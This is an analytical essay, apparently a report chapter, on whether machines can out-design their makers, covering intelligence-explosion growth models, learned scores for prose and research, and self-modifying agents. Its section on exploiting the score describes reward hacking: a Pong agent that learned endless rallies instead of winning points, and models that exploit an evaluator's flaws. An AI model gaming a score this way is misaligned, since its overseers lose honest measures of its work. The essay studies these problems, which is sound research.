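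Ashby's remedies depend on the problem. If a small change in a design makes only a small change in its performance, as with many aspects of an aircraft, the search can climb toward better designs without trying everything. It helps even more if the parts can be chosen separately. A design with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to search. If each part has its own test, 100,000 trials are enough, which take a little over a day at one per second. Few designs separate so neatly. Existing knowledge about a problem also narrows the search, and today's language models start with a great deal of it.

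### Samuel's denial

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) reported that checkers-playing machines could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmer gave the machine a list of factors, such as the number of pieces lost and how freely the others could move. The machine used the record of past games to adjust the weight of each factor to fit the games that ended in wins. Wiener concluded that such machines show originality in their tactics and in the weights they settle on, and he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

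Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, published a reply in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

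Samuel and Wiener agreed that Samuel's checkers program had beaten him, so their dispute depends on what "put in" means. If it covers every cause of the machine's behavior, including the rules of the game and the record of past games, then Samuel was right, but the same could be said of what upbringing and experience put into a person. If it means knowledge the programmer already had, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because he would not have lost to it if he had known how to play that well.

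Samuel's point about intentions still holds. The program found better ways to win, but Samuel had decided that it should try to win, and he had even supplied the list of factors. He seems to have cared more about intentions than about ability. In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still agreed that the danger of machines did not lie in an independent will and purpose, but he expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do.

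### Where the selector gets its standard

Ashby's selector has the same gap. His example was a machine that looks for a way to organize an economy under conditions that people give it: fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. The machine doesn't evaluate whether these are the right conditions. Turing's scheme was similar. In his comparison between teaching a machine and evolution, the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

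A designer's own skill matters less when success is easier to recognize than to achieve. Someone who plays chess badly can still see who won, so a weak player can build a machine that beats every grandmaster. The designer's skill also sets no limit on the machine's when the goal is faster software or a proof that a program can check. Buildings and novels are harder, because telling a great one from a good one takes much of the skill needed to make a great one, and a machine that learns from its designer's judgments may be limited by the designer's taste.

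A standard can also be easy to apply but wrong. Wiener imagined a learning machine that prepares for war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

A machine's search could itself produce a better evaluator, as long as some later result shows which evaluator was better. Ashby gave the example of company directors who appoint a personnel manager to choose the staff. The manager may be a much better judge of people than the directors are, and they can find this out by seeing how the staff perform. The chain of evaluators has to end in a person's decision or a test in the world. No formula can entirely replace that decision or test, because no general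 procedure can decide for every change to a program whether it is an improvement, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

The example of checkers is enough to refute the claim that a machine can do only what its designer could do. A narrower claim still stands: a machine needs a standard from somewhere, and where people can't supply a good one, it is not obvious how the machine would outdo them.

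### Thresholds for a chain reaction

A machine could outdo its designer without starting a chain of ever better machines. Turing compared an idea to a neutron entering a pile of nuclear fuel. In a small pile the reaction dies away, but above a critical size each neutron releases more than one other and the reaction grows. He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them prompts, on average, less than one new idea. A few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

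Zhang and colleagues quote a similar conjecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. He proposed that machines below a critical size of "complication" always build something simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become explosive. He never defined complication exactly, but he worked out that, to reproduce, a machine needs a description of itself that it both follows as instructions and copies into its offspring.

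Zhang and colleagues propose, by analogy, that a language model would need access to an adequate description of its own workings before it could keep improving itself without help, and they find no evidence that current models have this. But their mathematics applies to complete self-modification, which Good's chain may not require. Human researchers have improved language models for years without a full account of how the models work.

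### How the growth model works

We can't tell from either analogy where the threshold lies. Chalmers came closer with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought the increase might even be more than proportionate, since small differences in design ability between people can lead to very large differences in what they design. Economists have a model of research that makes the condition exact.

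Let A be a system's ability at AI research, measured as the amount of research work it can do per day on a fixed set of computers. A′/A is the rate at which A grows, as a fraction of its current level. Let R be the research effort going into improving A. The model is

A′/A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research ability helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of A makes the next given percentage of improvement twice as hard.

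As long as people do the research, R can grow independently of A. Once the machines do it themselves, R rises in step with A, and we can replace R with A, which gives

A′/A = k · A^(λ−β)

At each stage of the doubling from 2 to 4, A is twice what it was at the matching stage of the doubling from 1 to 2, so its proportional growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times as high. The same applies to later doublings, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

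If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, doubling ability speeds up research by a factor of about 2.3 but makes the remaining ideas twice as hard to find, so each doubling takes 2 / 2.3, or about 0.87, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … adds up to about 7.7 years, at which point ability becomes infinite on paper. If λ = 0.8, research speeds up by a factor of 1.74, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

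| λ, with β = 1 | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years |

The infinite result suggests that the model stops applying at some point. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that frictions in finite systems usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, bending the curve into an S shape. Nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research. In Chalmers's 2010 example, each generation takes half as long as the last, so λ − β would be 1 and ideas would hardly get harder to find.

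Even with λ = 0.8, where progress slows over time, ability in this model grows a thousandfold in 20 years and never reaches a ceiling. The starting speed can matter more than the exponents. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses separate parameters for how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over AI research and for whether it then speeds up or slows down. If the takeover made progress ten times as fast, the first doubling would take five weeks. Ten doublings would then take two years with λ = 0.8, compared with nearly six years for the accelerating case that starts at the old speed.

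### Estimating the returns

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times that ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1, so the data don't show which row of the table would apply.

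The data on effort and results are also poor, and estimates of r vary widely depending on which figures are used. When progress is steady, r is roughly the number of doublings of ability divided by the number of doublings of effort over the same period. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year on an older image-recognition test, and about sixfold a year by one estimate for modern models. If research effort grew fourfold a year, as the compute in the largest training runs did, r is 0.8 with the threefold figure and 1.3 with the sixfold one. If we instead measure effort by the number of researchers, and assume that it doubled every year, even the threefold figure gives 1.6.

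Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that accelerating progress is plausible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds on their work with a more detailed model. Agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because both rely heavily on the same estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, and an error in them would affect both.

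A few years of observation would not settle the matter either. If the first doubling takes one year, three doublings take 2.6 years when λ is 1.2 and 3.5 years when it is 0.8. A change in hiring or in spending on computers could easily hide that difference. All these estimates also come from a period when people did most of the research, and the returns may change once machines do it.

### Bottlenecks

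The model has only one kind of research effort, but real projects need several. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which go to work that machines cannot speed up, such as waiting for a factory or for a committee's approval. If machines do everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days. It can never take less than 20 days, however fast the machines get, so the overall speedup is at most fivefold. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law.

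A permanent bottleneck would eventually slow progress down, even if the first few doublings looked explosive. Once the project nears its fivefold limit, further gains in ability add almost nothing to the pace of research, while ideas keep getting harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, whatever λ was at the start.

Defenders of the explosion reply that the slow part can shrink. In AI research, the slow part is usually thought to be the computing time that experiments need. Eth and Davidson observe that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same progress that the slow part limits may also speed it up. If machines learned to do half of the remaining 20 days' work at high speed, the limit would rise from fivefold to tenfold.

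Designers may also be able to replace slow work with fast work. Ashby pointed out in 1956 that astronomers found Neptune in a few months by calculating its position from the irregular motion of Uranus, whereas searching the sky by telescope might have taken a lifetime. A machine that simulates a thousand engines before anyone builds one similarly replaces slow physical trials with faster calculation.

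These replies are persuasive for software, where most of the slow work is computation. But even there, developers have put much of the saving from better algorithms into larger training runs rather than quicker ones, which weakens the replies. The compute in the largest runs has kept growing about fourfold a year while algorithms improved. For work outside computers, the replies depend on how good the simulation is. Astronomers could find Neptune by calculation because they already knew the law of gravity, but nobody has an equally good law for how a new drug affects the body or how residents will feel about a housing estate.

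### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that believers in an intelligence explosion overlook how little a human brain achieves without language, tools, books and other people. Of the billions of people who have lived, he wrote, none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. He granted that civilization as a whole improves itself, but at a roughly steady pace. Scientific progress, he argued, has been closer to linear even though the resources going into science have grown exponentially.

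The point about lone brains counts against Good's picture of a single ultraintelligent machine more than against AI as it has developed. Language models are trained on much of what civilization has written down, and many copies can work together. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large organizations of people and list groups of cooperating agents as one way to reach it. Chollet's historical comparison is also incomplete, because scientists have greatly improved their instruments but still have roughly the same brains, whereas AI research can produce a better AI researcher.

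The point about steady progress is harder to dismiss. The philosopher David Thorstad developed it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that Good, Chalmers and others had not given enough evidence for the strong assumption that growth would be fast enough to leave people far behind. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that each doubling came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

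Yet in the model, that example supports the other side. The 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same four decades, so r is about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had done the research in proportion to their density. Better chips did not contribute in that proportion, and transistor density is not a measure of research ability.

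Thorstad's other evidence for this gap is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting. Genewein and colleagues accept that this could happen to AI in general. If each new step in capability needs ten times the effective compute, exponential growth in compute gives slow progress. But whether progress counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially.

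This leaves the objectors in a fairly good position on whether gains will compound. Nobody has shown whether they will, and the argument from 1965 can't settle it. The answer depends on quantities that researchers have so far measured badly, and on whether the thing that doubles is worth having more of.

### Faster improvement and originality

That last condition matters most for creative design, because the growth model does not include originality. Researchers commonly measure progress in AI software by fixing a score on some test and asking how much computing it takes to reach it. After a threefold gain, the same score takes a third as much computing. According to Genewein and colleagues, the gains so far have come mostly from many small changes that add up, and much less from a few breakthroughs. In Boden's terms, exploration within the existing rules could keep the growth going for a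 long time without any transformation of those rules.

Suppose a system that designs chairs becomes a thousand times faster, so that it can propose and test in a day what used to take almost three years. If its evaluator measures strength and cost, the chairs will get stronger and cheaper. They will get more original only if originality helps with strength or cost, as it sometimes does.

Speed can still help a machine find new ideas. An AI system trained a small language model for Conitzer, and he did not regard this as evidence that AI can introduce radically new ideas. But he added that AI has already produced new research ideas in other settings, and that researchers often stumble on a good idea just by trying many things. A machine that tries a thousand times as many things will stumble on good ideas more often.

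How much a system gains depends on which designs it tries and which it keeps. Ashby's theorem required a source of "inexhaustible variety", such as a noisy vacuum tube, which would eventually produce any possible chair, along with a great many useless ones. A language model produces far fewer useless designs because it has learned from chairs people already made, but for the same reason it may hardly ever propose one that nobody would have thought of. If it does, the evaluator has to recognize that the chair is good even though it is unlike any it knows. A system could double its research ability ten times without getting better at proposing original designs or at recognizing good ones.

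## Training a system to do what its builders cannot specify

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox. A programmer has to spell out the steps of a task before a computer can follow them, so Autor expected computers to take over work with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and leave people the work that depends on judgment and common sense. His examples of the latter included writing a persuasive paragraph and coming up with a hypothesis to explain something puzzling.

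Much of creative design depends on knowledge that people can't put into rules. Architects, for example, can't write down what separates a great building from a dull one. If machines could do only what people can specify, Good's chain would not extend to architecture. Turing's child machine was an early proposal for avoiding this problem, because its builders would need to know only how to make it learn. Autor also saw machine learning as a possible way around the paradox, though he found its results uneven at the time.

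### Four ways to train without rules

The most direct way is imitation. The system adjusts itself until its output resembles examples of what people did. Language models acquire most of their knowledge this way, from texts whose writers never had to explain how they wrote them. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), imitation usually trains a system faster and with fewer resources than rewards do, but the aim is not usually to surpass the expert. Imitation also requires someone who can do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, whose movements nobody can demonstrate.

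People can often recognize a good result that they couldn't produce, and preference learning relies on this. A person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program learns to score outputs in a way that predicts which one people will pick. The system then trains to produce outputs that score higher.

In self-play, a system plays a game against copies of itself, and the rules determine the winner. It needs no human examples, and its opponent improves as it does. The chess program AlphaZero learned this way, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that it far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which learned from human games as well as self-play, startled experts in 2016 with a move that hardly any person would have played. Creative design has no comparable rules for deciding, for example,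 which of two chairs is better.

Finally, an automatic checker can supply the reward. A program runs the system's code against tests, or verifies its proof line by line, and the system learns from whether it passed. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) compared this method with imitation on the same programming exercises. The student, a small coding model, solved 5.9 percent of a separate set of competition problems before training. Copying the solutions of stronger AI systems lowered this to 2.9 percent, while a reward for passing the tests raised it to 7.4 percent, after a peak of 8.8 percent during training. These percentages match 4, 2, 5 and 6 correct answers out of 68, so the differences may amount to only a few problems. Copying also lowered the student's score on an easier test, from 76.7 percent to between 69.3 and 74.0 percent, depending on which system it copied.

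Builders usually combine these methods. They first train a language model to imitate human text, then train it on preferences, checkers or both. Novels and buildings have no checker, and they don't produce a winner as a game does, so most creative design must rely on imitation, a learned score or both.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual formula for turning choices into a score is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

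where r is the score of an output and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly. A lead of 1 point means that about 73 percent prefer the higher-scoring output, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 percent. Training adjusts r until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that people actually made. Only differences matter, so adding 10 points to every score would change nothing, and the score can't tell anyone whether the better of two chairs is any good.

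Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that human comparisons could teach a machine something its builders didn't know how to specify. They trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. Three processes ran at the same time. The robot tried out movements and learned to raise its predicted score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The program refitted the score to all the choices so far. After 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

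Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for backflips by hand. Two years later, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared their method with training a robot on a hand-written backflip reward, so the goal was hard but not impossible to specify. A follow-up, *Preference Transformer* (2023), taught the same robot double backflips from 300 comparisons. The score had to depend on how many turns the robot had already made, and a score computed separately for each moment failed.

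The 2017 experiments also included tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the system. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. The method did worse on some video games. In Q\*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. A two-second clip shows whether a robot has landed on its foot, but nobody could judge a novel from two sentences or a housing estate from two photographs, so each comparison of such works takes much more time.

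### Training toward literary quality

Prose has no hidden reward to compare with. As *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) puts it, creative writing lacks ground-truth answers, so somebody has to judge it. A cheap solution is to ask a language model. The judging instructions in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tell a model that it has "clear and well-developed taste" and ask it to score short stories from 0 to 100, precisely enough that a difference of one or two points is meaningful.

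Telling a model that it has taste doesn't give it taste. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 4,729 pairs of texts for which people, mostly experts, had chosen the better one. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, agreed with them on 40.9 percent of the pairs, which is worse than chance. It did worst when one text was by a person and the other by a machine, because it tended to choose the machine's. In one example, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature.

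The researchers then trained a scorer on about a thousand AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They assumed that each edited version was better than the draft, so the writers never had to state a rule. The best scorer matched people's judgments on 74 percent of the pairs. It was right almost every time in one group of pairs that set human writing against AI writing, but only 67 percent of the time when both texts were by people. A commercial detector of AI text, which does not measure quality, reached 65 percent overall, so much of the scorer's success came from recognizing machine prose.

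The scorer was still useful in a design loop. For each of 100 drafts, a model wrote 20 edited versions, and the scorer picked one. Nine professional writers then ranked the scorer's choice, a random edit and the original draft without knowing which was which. The scorer's choice had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the scorer on 66 percent of all comparisons.

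In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to critique stories rather than write them. They had no example feedback for it to imitate. They rewarded feedback that fit the particular story, helped to improve it and addressed its most serious problem. Their model outperformed leading language models in both human and automatic evaluations. Judging feedback partly by how it affects the story is a good idea, because the model's advice can then be better than any in its training data.

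The largest gain in prose so far came from imitation. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and 28 writers from top American writing programs to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. All received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a detailed account of what should happen in the new one. The writers then compared passages in pairs without knowing the source, and never judged their own.

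When the models had only instructions, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and anything lower favors the human. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works. The odds ratio rose to 1.87, and the expert readers chose the machine's passage about 58 percent of the time for quality and 74 percent of the time for closeness to the author's style. A group of 516 college-educated readers favored the trained models even more. The median cost was $81 per author.

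So a machine learned a skill that no one has reduced to rules, well enough to beat trained writers. But those writers were imitating someone else's style, which may not be what they do best, and the machine never competed with the authors being imitated. The instructions also described the content of a passage the author had already written, so neither side had to decide what was worth writing about. The earlier paper *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* suggests that this matters. Models given a 30-word outline had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10, and the best newer models reached about 7 with a detailed outline. Writing students working from the same detailed outlines had a median of 8.6. These scores come from a scorer trained with student work marked 7.5 and prize-winning work marked 10, so they partly reflect its builders' opinion of who writes well.

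### Training toward research taste

Autor's other example, finding a good hypothesis, depends on research taste, which is judgment about which problems are worth pursuing and which approaches are likely to work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the standard. From 2.1 million papers, they made about 720,000 pairs from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They had a language model read and reason about the titles and abstracts of the two papers, and rewarded it if it picked the more-cited one.

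Training raised their best model's accuracy on the test pairs from 69.7 to 82.7 percent. An answer counted as right only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. Learning to spot famous authors or fashionable topics may explain a good part of the improvement, but not all of it. On pairs linked to the same professor or matched by topic, two of the models gained between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points from training, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test.

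Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose research. The second model read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This resembles self-play, except that a learned judge decides the winner instead of the rules of a game. Three other language models compared the trained model's ideas with the untrained model's and chose the trained model's 81.5 percent of the time.

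When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation data, the trained model still won 73 percent of the time, so most of the improvement didn't require any taste learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, and language models did all the judging, so the model may have learned to write proposals that sound important. Citations are also a questionable standard for originality. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers attract little attention at first and become influential much later, and a judge trained on early citations would learn to reject such papers.

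A different test suggests that models without such training have much weaker taste. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and write proposals, then measured how closely these matched the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers 18 percent as well as the human papers matched one another. The agents often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approach. To check whether the agents had found good ideas that researchers had missed, experts reviewed a sample without knowing who wrote what, and they rated the proposals that resembled no human paper lowest.

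### Whether imitation caps a system at the level of its teachers

A system that copies many people can do better than any one of them, for example by giving the answer that most of them would give. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time.

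Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed that a language model can take this kind of vote without anyone arranging it. They trained small models on the written moves of online chess games, without providing the board positions or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1300, yet both played at a level of about 1500. The effect depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses an option other than the most likely one. At normal temperature, the model makes each move about as often as the players it learned from, blunders included, and the researchers proved that under their assumptions such a model can never outperform the best of those players. Near zero, it always plays the most common move, which is usually sound because different players blunder in different ways.

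Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some, presumably where a weak player is likely to blunder.

Pooling fails when the teachers make the same mistakes. If all three judges learned from the same faulty textbook and are wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, as often as each judge alone. If they share an error on only 15 of every 100 questions, no number of judges can bring the majority above 85 percent. Pooling can also lower accuracy. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time and they err independently, a vote of three is right 35.2 percent of the time. In the chess experiment, a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in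 the stronger players' moves and think this is the reason.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that learns law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers can cover more subjects than any of them. It can also combine facts that no single teacher had put together. The researchers tested these ideas on simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. In one version, which tested voting, each expert knew 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, because their errors were scattered and the correct answer was usually the most common one.

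Combining different people's knowledge matters most for design. A boatbuilder knows how to bend wood and a physiotherapist knows what hurts a back, and a system that learned from both might design a chair that neither could. Boden calls this combinational creativity. It still uses only what somebody already knew. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Imitation alone can probably make a machine better than any individual, but we should not expect it to discover a material that nobody has tried.

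Training with rewards doesn't have this limit, because the system tries new things and learns from the results. AlphaZero, for example, had no teachers to match. When the reward is a score learned from people's judgments, the system is limited by how well people can judge the task rather than how well they can do it. Pooling also helps here, since a score fitted to thousands of comparisons averages out the judges' lapses and may be more consistent than any one judge, though it will also contain every prejudice they share.

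### Exploiting the score

A learned score is only an estimate of quality, and training favors whatever raises the score. Suppose a story judge is excellent except that it adds three points to any story whose last line mentions rain. If one story in a thousand ends that way, the flaw affects about one in 500 random pairs, so testing the judge on such pairs will barely detect it. But when a model trains against the judge, the few stories that end with rain get unusually high scores, so the model writes more of them until every story ends with rain. The judge's accuracy on ordinary stories therefore doesn't show how it will behave on the stories that training produces.

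Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the game of Pong, using a program with access to the real reward to make the comparisons instead of people. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the score, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up endless, repetitive rallies. The score was based only on early clips, and it reflected only part of the real reward. The researchers' main remedy was to keep collecting comparisons of the system's latest behavior, so that they could correct the score soon after a new trick appeared.

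For prose, the errors would be hardest to avoid late in training. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, writers agreed with the scorer 80 percent of the time when it scored two texts more than 3 points apart, but only 55 percent of the time when the gap was half a point or less. A well-trained model's texts all score highly, so most gaps are small and choosing by score is little better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that a model that keeps refining its work for another language model may learn to exploit that evaluator's weaknesses, which is partly why they trained their own scorer on experts' edits.

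Builders also add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, as Tong and colleagues did. This makes the score harder to exploit because the strangest outputs, where the score is least reliable, receive the largest penalties. It also discourages originality, because a story unlike anything the original model would write is penalized even if it is excellent.

### Why outputs grow alike

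Another drawback of this kind of training seems to be that outputs become more similar. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes repetition within one model from resemblance between models from different companies. The best-known evidence for both comes from Jiang and colleagues (2025), who asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups.

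*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that Jiang and colleagues never measured how similar people's answers are, so the similarity of models' answers means little. The objection is fair, since a great many people might say that time is a river if we asked 1,250 of them for a metaphor. But some studies do compare models with people. One described in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* found that the variety each additional essay adds to a collection falls faster for models' essays than for people's. Rusia and colleagues found more repetition in models' web pages than in human designers'. So the narrowing is probably real, but the time metaphors don't show how large it is.

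The usual explanation is the training that follows imitation, especially training on preferences. The formula shows how this training could reduce variety. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer a river metaphor to one in which time is a thief, which gives the river a reward 1 point higher. With the penalty for straying, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/w), where r is the answer's reward and w is the weight of the penalty. If the model used both metaphors equally often and w is 0.25, it will now use the river e⁴ times as often as the thief, or about 98 percent of the time, even though 27 percent of people preferred the thief.

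Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the cause of similar answers lies earlier than preference training, in the objective of predicting likely text. They examined four models after each stage of training, using 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model imitates examples of helpful replies. The later stages, including training on preferences, made them only slightly more similar.

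Next, they tried to change the metaphors a model tended to use by giving it a small set of example replies, including one that said time is a sandwich, made in the morning and eaten at noon. The model did not adopt that metaphor and still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. One extra example of a metaphor it already tended to use had a large effect, raising that metaphor's share to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic.

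The researchers also tested models that had only learned to predict text. When asked only to complete a sentence about time, these models compared it to a variety of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put a cheerful, chatbot-like offer of help before the same sentence, one model compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, and another compared it to a thief in 85 percent.

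These experiments show that preference training can't be the only cause, but they are weaker evidence that the prediction objective is a cause. A model that predicted text perfectly would use each metaphor as often as people do, and the models did give varied answers to the plain request. The web now contains a lot of chatbot text, so a model that continues a chatbot's greeting with a chatbot's favorite metaphor may be predicting correctly. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the models' training texts, and they tested metaphors on only five topics. Most likely, models pick up their favorite metaphors by learning to predict text, and later training makes those metaphors dominant.

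Low temperature has the same effect, and it made the chess models better than the players they learned from. Always choosing the most common move removes blunders, but also any brilliant move that only one player in a thousand would find. In chess at that level, the trade is worth making. A designer who always makes the most common choice will make sound but familiar chairs.

### Attempts to restore variety

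The simplest ways to make a model's answers more varied are to change the prompt or the temperature. Rusia and colleagues reviewed several studies of such changes and concluded that they often have little effect, and that even where they help more, a single model's answers remain less varied than people's.

*CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a deeper intervention that adjusts a model's internal weights to favor more divergent answers. The test asked models for words as unrelated to one another as possible. Before the adjustment, ten favorite words made up 25.5 percent of each model's answers on average, and models from three companies all relied on "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone". The adjustment cut the share of favorites by 10.2 percentage points. The benefit was much smaller on longer answers, where similarity fell by about 2 to 6 percent. The result for longer answers is more relevant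 here because single words are very unlike designs.

Changing the training examples can work if builders persist. A model that did not pick up a sandwich metaphor from its training examples learned it after five to seven copies. But this only adds another habitual metaphor and doesn't make the model more inventive. Training on a single author's books also made the prose sound much less like a machine's. A detector recognized 97 percent of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3 percent of those by the author-trained models. Thirty such models may well differ as much as their authors do, though the study did not measure this, and each would still be confined to one author's way of writing.

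A more ambitious plan would reward originality directly. Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that language models are capable of transformational creativity, but they allow for an exception if later training pushes a model away from what it learned from people, so such training may be necessary. But a system can exploit a score for originality as easily as any other score, for example by producing nonsense, which is very original. The system therefore also needs a judge of usefulness that works on unfamiliar designs, where human preferences are least informative. An automatic checker can fill that role for algorithms, however unusual, but it can't judge whether an unusual building is useful.

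## Experiments with systems that redesign themselves

An AI agent is partly a program, so automatic checkers can test changes to it. Researchers have therefore tested Good's idea on a small scale by letting agents rewrite their own code and checking whether the new versions work better.

### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Software that revises its own methods is much older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EURISKO stored these rules as code, which let it write new rules, change old ones and test them. But it needed a person to evaluate the results. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works on self-improving programs, pointed out in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and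 removed rules that led nowhere.

*Goedel Machines* (2003) describes Schmidhuber's later design for a machine that would not need this help. The Gödel machine exists only in theory. It has a fixed goal and keeps searching for a mathematical proof that changing its own code in some way would help it achieve more of that goal. It makes the change only after finding a proof, and the theory accounts for the time lost to finding proofs.

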